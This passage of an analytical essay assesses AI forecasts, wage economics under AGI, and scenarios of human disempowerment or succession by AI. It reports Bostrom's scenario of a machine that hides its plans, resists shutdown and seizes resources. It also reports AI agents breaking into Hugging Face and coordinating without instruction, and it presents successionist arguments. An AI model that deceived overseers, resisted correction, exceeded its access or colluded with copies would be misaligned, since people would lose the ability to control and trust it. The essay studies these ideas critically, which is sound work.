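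The difference between 86% and about half comes mainly from who graded the predictions and how strictly. Kurzweil predicted, for example, that by 2009 people would create most text by speaking to computers. Speech recognition worked by then, so a generous grader could give some credit, but most people were still typing. The volunteers had no stake in the score, but they weren't experts, and the total gives a trivial prediction about gadgets the same weight as an important one about intelligence.

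Judging forecasts strictly by their deadlines also hides how close some misses were. Kurzweil expected that by 2019 people would be forming relationships with automated personalities as companions and teachers. That was mostly false in 2019 but is plainly true in 2026. His worst errors tend to concern hardware that people would have to wear or build into their surroundings, such as displays in contact lenses. This pattern is mildly encouraging for his 2029 forecast, which is about software, but his record of being several years early counts against the exact date.

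### Do people place it within their own lifetimes?

Many people suspect that forecasters choose dates that let them live to see the event. Pattie Maes of MIT noticed in the 1990s that several colleagues expected uploading a mind to a computer to become possible around the time they would turn 70. The journalist Joel Garreau made a similar observation, and Kevin Kelly named the pattern the Maes–Garreau law.

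Armstrong and Kaj Sotala tested the law in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012). From a collection of 257 statements about AI going back to 1950, they took the 95 that gave a date for human-level AI. For the forecasters whose ages they could find, they compared the predicted date with the year the forecaster could expect to die. If the law were true, most of the predicted dates would be close to that year. Only about a fifth were within five years of it, so the evidence did not support the law.

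Armstrong and Sotala found that more than a third of the forecasts put human-level AI 15 to 25 years away, whatever year they were made. A forecast of about 20 years is near enough to attract interest and far enough away that few people will remember to check it. The two researchers also reported that experts and non-experts made much the same forecasts, but AI Impacts later traced this result to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed.

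The dates in recent forecasts have moved closer or stayed fixed rather than receding. The AI Impacts surveys put machines that can do every task 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away in 2024. If researchers had kept saying "45 years", the 2024 forecast would have been 2069 rather than 2042. Kurzweil's date of 2029 has not changed since 1999, so the wait has shrunk from thirty years to three. That doesn't make either date right, but a habit of always predicting the same wait cannot alone explain them. However, the 2024 survey's 18 years does fall within the popular range of 15 to 25.

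### Forecasts that were too cautious

Forecasters asked to predict specific test results have recently made the opposite mistake of expecting too little progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scored the questions that had been settled by 2025 and found that participants had underestimated AI, superforecasters most of all. AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, a result to which superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance and AI experts 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

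The institute's 2026 panel repeated the error almost at once. Its members forecast the length of the longest software task that an AI model would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, with length measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April, and the median forecasts were 3.4 hours for experts and 3.5 for superforecasters. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview.

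The largest forecasting error may be in mathematics. Respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey expected AI to need 22 years to prove theorems that top journals would publish, and 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, according to VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*. The second forecast implies 2050. Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of these problems, 24 years before that, although their proof may not count as AI solving the problem alone. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about an easier version, in which AI only had to help substantially. The median expert gave that a 60% chance by 2040, and a quarter of experts gave it 30% or less.

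These errors concern work that is easy to check, so they do not show that forecasts of human-level AI are too late by the same amount. Experts have been too optimistic about whole jobs. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they did within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later hospitals are still hiring radiologists. Forecasters seem to expect AI to pass tests later than it does, while overestimating how much of a job those tests cover.

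### Grading "AI 2027"

Kokotajlo and Lifland graded the first part of the scenario "AI 2027" in February 2026. For each measurable forecast about 2025, they compared the actual change with the predicted change. Overall, progress was about 65% as fast as predicted. One of the forecasts that missed was that AI agents would solve 85% of a standard set of programming problems by mid-2025, when the best published scores were about 75%. Kokotajlo and Lifland judged most of the forecasts without numbers to be on schedule.

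The scenario has AI overtaking the best human programmers 23 months after its publication. At 65% of the scenario's pace, this would take about 35 months and happen around March 2028. But this calculation assumes a constant pace, while the scenario's central premise is that progress accelerates.

METR's assessment of Anthropic allows a rough check for 2026. Its estimates imply that progress at the company in October was about 1.6 times as fast as it would have been without AI's help (1.9 divided by 1.2). The scenario reaches 1.5 times in early 2026, which would put reality some months behind it, broadly in line with the earlier grade. The comparison is loose because METR measured test scores, while the scenario refers to progress in algorithms.

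The authors' expectations have moved both later and earlier. At publication, they considered 2027 the most likely year, but their central estimates were later. In December 2025 they released a new model that put full automation of programming about three years later than their previous model had. In April 2026 they moved their estimates earlier, partly because METR's measure had been doubling about every four months. Changes of this size within half a year suggest that nobody should rely on any single version of the forecast.

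So far, only the least controversial forecasts in "AI 2027" have been graded. Better agents and faster coding were extensions of existing trends. The forecasts that made the scenario famous, about superintelligence and its consequences, concern events that are still in the future, and good grades on the early forecasts are little evidence that the later ones are right.

### A secular religion?

Some critics think the forecasts are better explained by the hopes of the people making them. In Ken MacLeod's 1998 novel *The Cassini Division*, a character mocks the singularity as "the Rapture for nerds", a reference to the belief that Christ will carry the faithful up to heaven. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier has argued since 2000 that such ideas amount to a new religion within engineering culture and encourage people to think too highly of machines and too little of one another.

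In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made the most detailed comparison of Kurzweil's and Moravec's books with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. Both describe a flawed world that a perfect one will soon replace, and both promise the faithful new bodies free of sickness and death. God brings this about in the older texts, while evolution and technology do in the newer ones. Geraci also thought these promises helped researchers win attention and funding.

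The comparison with religion explains a good deal about the movement. Immortality is central to Kurzweil's books, although nothing in the growth equation refers to it, and he has spoken of using AI to recreate his dead father. The comparison also helps to explain why the Singularitarians organised to bring the singularity about rather than just forecast it. It may also explain why missed dates have done so little damage, since people who share a hope and a community have reasons to stay when a date passes. It fits others less well. Good promised nobody salvation in his paper, and Yudkowsky now expects superintelligence to kill everyone.

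None of this shows that the forecasts are false. Nuclear weapons worked, even though people also described them in apocalyptic language. If Kurzweil wants to live forever, readers have good reason to check his data and give his personal confidence little weight, but his motive doesn't change the price of computing. Most respondents to the AI Impacts surveys were academics with no known link to the movement, and they too think there is a substantial chance of human-level AI within decades.

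Disbelief also has social causes. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026) reports that academic researchers avoided speculating about the future because earlier promises had given the field a bad name during the "AI winters", periods when funding and interest collapsed. Their caution was sensible for their careers but, like the enthusiasts' hopes, it was not evidence about AI.

The religious comparison is much less damaging because Vinge's and Kurzweil's forecasts can be proved wrong. Vinge's deadline is the end of 2030, and Kurzweil's is the end of 2029. But "singularity" has so many meanings that a believer can nearly always find one that has come true. Kurzweil's bet with Kapor avoids this problem because the two men agreed on the test more than twenty years before either could know the result.

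## In what sense might machines supersede humans?

The claim that machines will supersede humans can mean that they will do certain tasks better than people, that they will take people's jobs, or that they will exist instead of people. The second and third claims don't follow from superior ability alone, so people who agree about how capable machines will become can still disagree about them.

| Claim | Extra premise it needs |
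|---|---|
| Machines do particular tasks better | None, since this is already true of many tasks |
| Machines do all cognitive work better | Developers can build the abilities that machines still lack |
| People are no longer needed for most work | Machines are cheap and plentiful, and customers and laws reserve little work for people |
| People no longer decide what happens | Machines take power, or people hand it over and cannot get it back |
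| Humanity is replaced | Whoever is in control does not keep humans alive, or people turn into something else |
| Replacement would be good | The successors matter more, and this justifies losing humanity |

The philosopher Shannon Vallor (2024) objected in *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think* that calling AI "superhuman" erases what is most important about being human. The objection to the word is fair, since a machine could outperform everyone at paid work without being anyone's friend or parent. It matters less for the later claims, because an employer or an army only needs the machine to perform well.

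The table lists the claims from least to most extreme, but events need not happen in that order. In Butler's 1863 letter, people lose the power to decide while they are still busy tending the machines. In a sudden takeover, most people might still have jobs when they lost control.

### Working alongside better machines

People could keep working even if machines did everything better, because of comparative advantage. David Ricardo used this idea in 1817 to explain why two countries can both gain from trade even when one is better at making everything. Suppose that in an hour a machine can design 100 parts or answer 20 letters, while a person can design one part or answer ten letters. To answer ten letters, the machine would give up half an hour in which it could have designed 50 parts, while the person would give up only one part. The machine's owner gains by paying the person to answer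 letters at any hourly wage below the value of 50 parts.

This ensures that the person can earn something, but it might not be enough to live on, because the owner could rent more machine time instead. If an hour of machine time costs $2, a machine can answer ten letters for $1, so nobody will pay a person more than $1 an hour to answer them. The person can earn $40 an hour only if machines are so scarce that an hour of their time costs $80. As companies build more machines, that price falls, and so does the most that a person can earn.

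Horses also had a comparative advantage, but the number of horses and mules on American farms fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million by 1960, because the work a horse could still do was often worth less than the cost of keeping it.

Working together also takes time and effort, which the simple example leaves out. Benzell and Fradkin's *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?* describes a common comparison between humans alongside AGI and ants alongside humans. People do not hire ants, partly because nobody can explain the job to them. Some people argue that an AGI would still benefit from trading with much weaker beings, since its own time would always have other uses. But if a human colleague thought a thousand times more slowly than the machines, they could spend more time waiting for the work and checking it than the work was worth.

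### Where wages would settle

The economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, worked out what happens to wages in the long run if computers can do any kind of work, given enough computing power. He includes physical work, which computers do by controlling machines, and assumes that computing power keeps growing without limit. The amount of a given type of work that gets done is

X = L + Q/α

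L is the work people do, Q is the computing power assigned to it, and α is the computing power needed to replace one person.

Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, from supplementary work, such as crafts and hospitality. The economy cannot keep growing unless bottleneck work grows with it, so computers must eventually do it, since the number of people is fixed. People can still work alongside them, but each person is then worth only the computing power they save:

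wage = A × α

A is the extra output from one more unit of computing power. In the long run, neither A nor α rises, so wages stop growing while output keeps rising with the supply of computers, and so labour's share of income falls towards zero.

Jobs still done by humans would not pay better, because if a worker's wage exceeded the cost of the computing power needed to replace them, someone would automate the job. Restrepo applies this even to therapists, since enough computing power could provide one that is always available and never tired. His reasoning is weaker when customers specifically want to pay for a human. Computers have been better than the best chess players for decades, but fans still follow human champions.

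How long machines stay scarce depends heavily on α. Restrepo puts the world's total computing capacity at about 10²¹ calculations per second and a human brain's at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸. On those figures, all the world's computers could replace only 1,000 to 100,000 people. Matching eight billion people would take 80,000 to 8 million times as much capacity, which growth of 2.5-fold a year would reach in 12 to 17 years. But if Chan and colleagues are right that one company's computers could run millions of AI researchers, AI needs far less computing power per worker than the estimated capacity of a brain, and scarcity would protect wages for a much shorter time.

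More surprisingly, Restrepo finds that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI. Suppose a small, representative group of them moved to a zone without AGI and worked as people did before it. They would produce as much as they used to earn. In a competitive economy, their leaving would cut output elsewhere by the amount of their current wages. Such an economy already produces as much as it can, so the move cannot raise total output. Their current wages must therefore be at least as high as their old ones.

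However, this works only if the zone needs nothing but human skill. Real workers also need land, energy and equipment, for which they would have to outbid the AGI economy. Restrepo recognises this problem but expects AI to help expand the supply of land and energy. He also compares wages with those in an economy where computers do none of the work. Those wages are easier to exceed than the wages of today's workers, who already use computers.

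Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh reached a bleaker result in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). In their model, tasks differ in complexity, and machines can do increasingly complex ones over time. If there is no limit to how complex human work can be, and enough of it is very complex, people can keep moving to harder tasks and wages may rise forever. If there is a limit, wages collapse once machines reach it. Wages can also fall earlier if automation spreads faster than investment in new machines. The result probably differs from Restrepo's partly because workers in this model already benefit from plentiful capital, so they have more to lose when that capital can replace them.

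The transition could be rough even if people end up comfortable. When computing power is scarce, Restrepo expects companies to automate each task only once human labour becomes expensive enough, so wages change gradually. When computing power is plentiful but the algorithms for some tasks don't exist yet, workers with skills that machines still lack can earn very high wages, which then drop as soon as a new system can do the last part of their job.

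Even if wages were low, people could avoid poverty by living on income from shares, taxes on AI companies, or public ownership of computing power, an option Restrepo suggests. These arrangements depend on people keeping enough political power to set them up and defend them.

### A sudden loss of control

Nick Bostrom gave the best-known account of a sudden takeover in *Superintelligence*. He argued that a machine could combine great intelligence with almost any final goal, so a more intelligent machine would not necessarily have better goals. He also argued that machines with very different goals would have similar reasons to acquire resources and avoid being switched off. Even a machine whose only goal was to settle a mathematical conjecture could benefit from more computers. In his scenario, a machine becomes very good at improving itself, hides its plans while people could still stop it,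 and acts openly once they can't.

A machine takeover requires much more than intelligence. The machine's goals must conflict with human ones, people must fail to notice in time, and its lead must be large enough that nobody else can resist, including people with machines of their own.

The lead is perhaps the easiest of these to doubt. If several companies are a few months apart, a machine that tried to seize power would face others nearly as capable. But the machines might work together. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that copies of a system can coordinate on something nobody asked for. They also left enough evidence for people to find out what they had done.

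Another objection is that machines would have no reason to get rid of people because, as Gregory Stock (2026) argues in *'We're the best servants anyone could dream of!'*, humans are incredibly useful to a superintelligence. This is true only until robots can run power stations and chip factories without people. Stock himself finds it plausible that within 200 years people will seem like ants to superintelligences, which could destroy them without meaning to.

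Critics also point out that today's AI systems learn from human writing and from training that rewards them for being helpful, which makes them unlike a machine with one fixed goal. Supporters of Bostrom's view answer that training rewards behaviour that looks good, and a machine waiting for a chance to pursue other goals would also behave well. This answer is logically sound but proves little, because it would fit almost any good behaviour. A convincing case would need other evidence, such as signs of hidden goals inside a system or different behaviour when it has no sign of being monitored.

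### A gradual loss of control

People might also lose control without machines plotting against them, one machine dominating the others or AI suddenly becoming much more capable. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve human interests fairly well for two reasons. People deliberately steer them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. These systems also depend on people's work and thought, so a state that let its population starve would eventually collapse.

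AI could weaken both kinds of influence. A strike achieves little if machines can do the work. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to care what citizens want than one funded by taxes on their wages. A company that requires human approval for every decision may lose business to one that doesn't, so managers delegate more to AI even if they would prefer not to. Kulveit and colleagues add that people may stop training for jobs they expect machines to take, which leaves fewer skilled people and makes the machines more necessary.

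These changes can reinforce one another. A company that grows rich by replacing workers can spend some of that money to influence politicians and public opinion, which helps it replace more workers. Voters might use the state to protect their economic position, but their influence over the state would be weakening along with that position.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people may live better than ever but have little say over an economy that increasingly serves machines. In absolute disempowerment, machines outbid people for land, energy and raw materials, and people cannot afford necessities even though the economy is rich. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) traces a similar route from lost jobs to unmet basic needs. It concludes that much of the protection would have to come after companies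 build AI, through managing its use and making sure people's needs are met.

Oil states offer some evidence on whether governments stop serving people they do not need to tax. Saudi Arabia and Qatar have lived mainly on oil and gas, and have given their citizens a good deal of money but little political power. Norway also became rich from oil and remained a democracy, but it was democratic long before it found oil, and most Norwegians still work and pay tax. The comparison suggests that strong institutions can survive a new source of income, but it cannot show whether they would survive if hardly anyone's work were needed.

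*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that gradual scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress while people lose power. Mass unemployment could lead to strikes, new governments or sabotage long before people became powerless, and any of these might slow AI down. The main advantage of gradual change over a sudden takeover is that it gives people time to respond. Kulveit and colleagues reply that people may see the problem and still fail to coordinate, because whoever holds back first ends up worse off.

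AI could also make coordination easier. If every citizen had an AI adviser that reliably served their interests, it could warn them when a policy would reduce their influence and help them organise against it. Kulveit and colleagues accept that individual systems might do what their designers intend, but consider this insufficient. They are right that a loyal adviser cannot remove the pressure of competition. However, some person, company or law has to grant machines money or legal authority, so there would be many occasions to refuse.

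The two accounts imply different safeguards. Making individual AI systems trustworthy would prevent most of what Bostrom fears, but would only partly address gradual disempowerment. A sudden takeover might leave hardly any measurable signs, but gradual disempowerment should leave some, such as a falling share of income from work and a growing share of decisions that no person reviews.

Humans could lose control to machines without dying out. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes an employee of a large AI company who expects a "hopefully benevolent" AI to rule humanity permanently. He does not want this, but thinks it much better than the outcome he fears most, in which everyone dies. Extinction would require a further step. The machines in charge might not care whether people survive, they might want the resources people need to live, or people might stop having children.

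### Mind children and gods

Some writers expect that further step and welcome it. The roboticist Hans Moravec argued in *Mind Children* (1988) that intelligent machines would be humanity's descendants, inheriting human culture instead of genes and eventually outgrowing their parents as children do. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes a passage saying that our genes "have finally outsmarted themselves" by producing the things that will replace us. In Moravec's later book *Robot* (1999), people first enjoy a comfortable retirement funded by robot industries.

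Hugo de Garis, who worked on building artificial brains, expected a much more violent transition. In *The Artilect War* (2005), he predicted that humanity would split over whether to build "artilects", machines trillions of times more intelligent than people. "Cosmists" would see building them as humanity's highest purpose, while "Terrans" would be willing to kill to prevent it. De Garis feared a war that would kill billions in the second half of this century. He leaned towards the Cosmists but admitted he was torn.

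His prediction assumes that both sides recognise the decision in advance and can organise around it. If AI improves through many commercially useful steps, the Terrans may never know when they have to fight. But he took seriously that many people would not consent to being replaced, which Moravec's family metaphor hides.

### Sutton's case for succession

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, thinks that succession is inevitable. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave a four-step argument:

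1. No government or organisation can decide for humanity as a whole how the world should run.
2. Researchers will eventually find out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human level, so they will reach superintelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

Patel accepted all four steps, but the first and last are open to question. Countries have restricted some technologies without a common government, including chemical weapons and nuclear tests, though imperfectly. The most intelligent people do not generally rule the rest. The comparison between humans and other animals supports the fourth step better, but no animal designed humans or wrote the laws about what they could own. Sutton said that power would pass to AI or to "augmented humans", so his argument could be sound even if people's own enhanced descendants ended up in charge.

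Sutton then argued that people should feel proud. He described four stages of the universe, from stars to planets to life to designed beings. Living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas designed minds could understand and deliberately change themselves. He thought people could choose to see AI systems as their offspring or as strangers.

Patel replied that kinship is not enough. The Nazis were human, and people would rightly worry about handing power to a future generation of them. He suggested that people should at least try to give AI good values, as parents do with children, without planning its whole life. Sutton doubted that there are universal values to teach. He did agree, in effect, that change should be voluntary and "not imposed on people". This is hard to reconcile with his belief that the change is inevitable, because people cannot freely accept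 something that will happen even if they refuse.

According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, he also thinks that treating powerful AI systems as slaves would be unethical and that some might deserve to be citizens. If machines turn out to have interests of their own, that is a serious reason to share rights with them, but not a reason for existing citizens to disappear.

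### The worthy successor

Daniel Faggella, an entrepreneur who runs an AI research and publishing company, accepts that not every successor would be good. He wants people to build a "worthy successor". Sutner's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* quotes him defining this as a being with more ability, intelligence and moral value than all of humanity. He expects humanity to fade out soon after AGI and hopes it can at least find "a nice way of bowing out".

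Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) reports on a symposium that Faggella held in New York in September 2025, attended by staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. He compared consciousness to a flame and humanity to the torch that carries it. He asked why people should insist on remaining the torch if AI could carry the flame further and experience forms of bliss that people cannot imagine. One researcher from a large AI company told the reporter that human extinction would be acceptable because the human spirit would live on in AI systems, which had learned from human writing.

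The obvious objection is that nobody has asked the people who would be replaced, and a few researchers at a party cannot consent for eight billion others. Faggella could answer that nobody consented to evolution or the industrial revolution either. But no one planned evolution, and a person who deliberately causes an outcome is responsible for it in a way that no one is responsible for an accident.

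Vox's reporter objected that value is always value to someone, and that people are valuable to themselves. *Why I am not a successionist* makes a similar point with a story about chimpanzees that raise llamas for meat. The llamas become intelligent and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. The piece favours having humanity's actual descendants spread through space, even if they did so more slowly and produced less total happiness than an AI would.

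A comment on *Alignment and succession* identifies the difficulty with this position. Anyone who says what makes humans valuable, such as their capacity for love, has to admit that another being could have more of it. They need not accept replacement, though, because people can reasonably care about particular individuals as well as qualities. A parent would not exchange a child for a more loving one. But this defence works best for people who already exist. It is less help in deciding whether humans or machines should be alive in a thousand years, if everyone alive today first lives a full life.

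Even if the successors would be more valuable than humans, that would not mean humans had to go. Earth receives less than a billionth of the Sun's energy, so a civilisation spreading through the galaxy could leave the planet to humans and give up almost none of the energy available to it. Faggella's flame metaphor supports creating successors, but not getting rid of humans. Whether powerful machines would in fact leave Earth alone is a separate question, and Bostrom's argument gives reason to worry that they would not.

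The case for a worthy successor also depends on the successor having experiences. Bostrom compared a future with technological marvels but no conscious beings to a Disneyland without children. A machine could feel nothing and still meet the behavioural definition that Chalmers used. There is no agreed test for consciousness in machines, and a system trained on human writing can describe feelings fluently whether or not it has them. People who relied on such descriptions when replacing humanity would risk permanently losing the conscious experience they wanted to preserve.

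### Becoming the machines

Ray Kurzweil expects machines to become part of humanity rather than replace it. He predicts that tiny robots in the bloodstream will connect people's brains to computers during the 2030s, and that by 2045 this merger will have multiplied human intelligence enormously.

Merging with machines is less reassuring if the artificial part of a person grows much faster than the brain. Suppose the two start out equal, and the artificial part doubles in power every year while the brain stays the same. After ten years, the brain does less than 0.1% of the thinking. Kurzweil accepts that the artificial part will dominate but thinks the person will continue through it. Someone who disagreed could describe the same events as humanity's gradual replacement.

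The philosopher Émile Torres argues in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026) that the debate about successors obscures this possibility. Many people in technology who reject replacement by AI still hope that transformed versions of humans will replace the biological species. For people who do not want to be transformed, or cannot afford it, the result could be much the same as replacement by AI. A biologist at Faggella's symposium expected only a select group to make the transition.

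Elon Musk's remarks show how hard the positions are to tell apart. In October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Torres (2026) notes in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers took this to mean that AI should replace humanity. The metaphor suggests a handover, but Musk did not say in the post what should happen to people afterwards, and he has also promoted brain implants as a way for humans to keep up.

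Uploading, which means moving a person's mind to a computer, would go further than implants. Moravec imagined a robot surgeon that scans a thin layer of a patient's brain, simulates it, and lets the patient switch between the tissue and the simulation. When the patient can no longer tell the difference, the surgeon removes that layer and goes on to the next. At the end, the skull is empty and the patient is running on a computer.

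Whether the patient survives depends partly on whether the simulation is conscious. Some philosophers, including John Searle, hold that simulating a brain would not produce a mind, any more than simulating a storm makes anything wet. Chalmers thinks that a system with the same internal computational structure as a brain would have the same kinds of experience. He argues that otherwise a patient's experience would have to fade or vanish during the replacement while they still sincerely reported that nothing had changed. This is a strong argument against gradual fading, but it applies only to close copies of brains, so it gives no reason to think that an AI with a very different design is conscious.

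A conscious upload might not be the person who was scanned. If a scanner copied a person's brain without harming it, the original would still be there, and few people would agree to die because a copy existed. Destroying the original during the scan doesn't seem to make the copy any more that person. Chalmers weighed this problem against the case for gradual replacement, in which no single step looks like a death, and considered gradual uploading the safer choice. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that identity is not what matters, and that it should be enough if someone continues with the same memories, character and plans.

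If everyone uploaded their minds, an outside observer might be unable to tell whether humanity had survived. The uploads would say that it had, but they would say so even if each were a new person with a dead person's memories. Intelligence amplification, Vinge's preferred route, raises this problem less sharply as long as the original brain remains in use.

### Superintelligence as a tool

Someone can expect superintelligence within a few years and still reject the claims that machines will replace human workers, take control or outlast humanity. They might think that people will keep working because chips remain scarce or because customers want human carers and teachers, and that people will stay in charge because machines carry out limited tasks and return the results for approval. On this view, people would still make the decisions and would have no reason to let themselves die out.

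In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler argued that companies could provide superhuman abilities through many separate AI services, such as designing software or planning a supply chain, without building one machine with long-term goals of its own. People already rely on experts who know far more than they do. A president with no knowledge of physics can decide whether to build a nuclear reactor, provided the advisers are honest and someone can check their work.

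At Faggella's symposium, the former congressman Brad Carson defended a similar view, saying that AI could be "just a tool for us". Most of the audience disagreed. A superintelligent tool may be possible, but a system that can act alone for months may be more profitable than one that keeps asking for permission. Companies have already given AI agents a good deal of this freedom.

Governments can reserve a decision for people even when a machine could make it faster. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement covers only that decision, and neither country can inspect the other's systems to check compliance.
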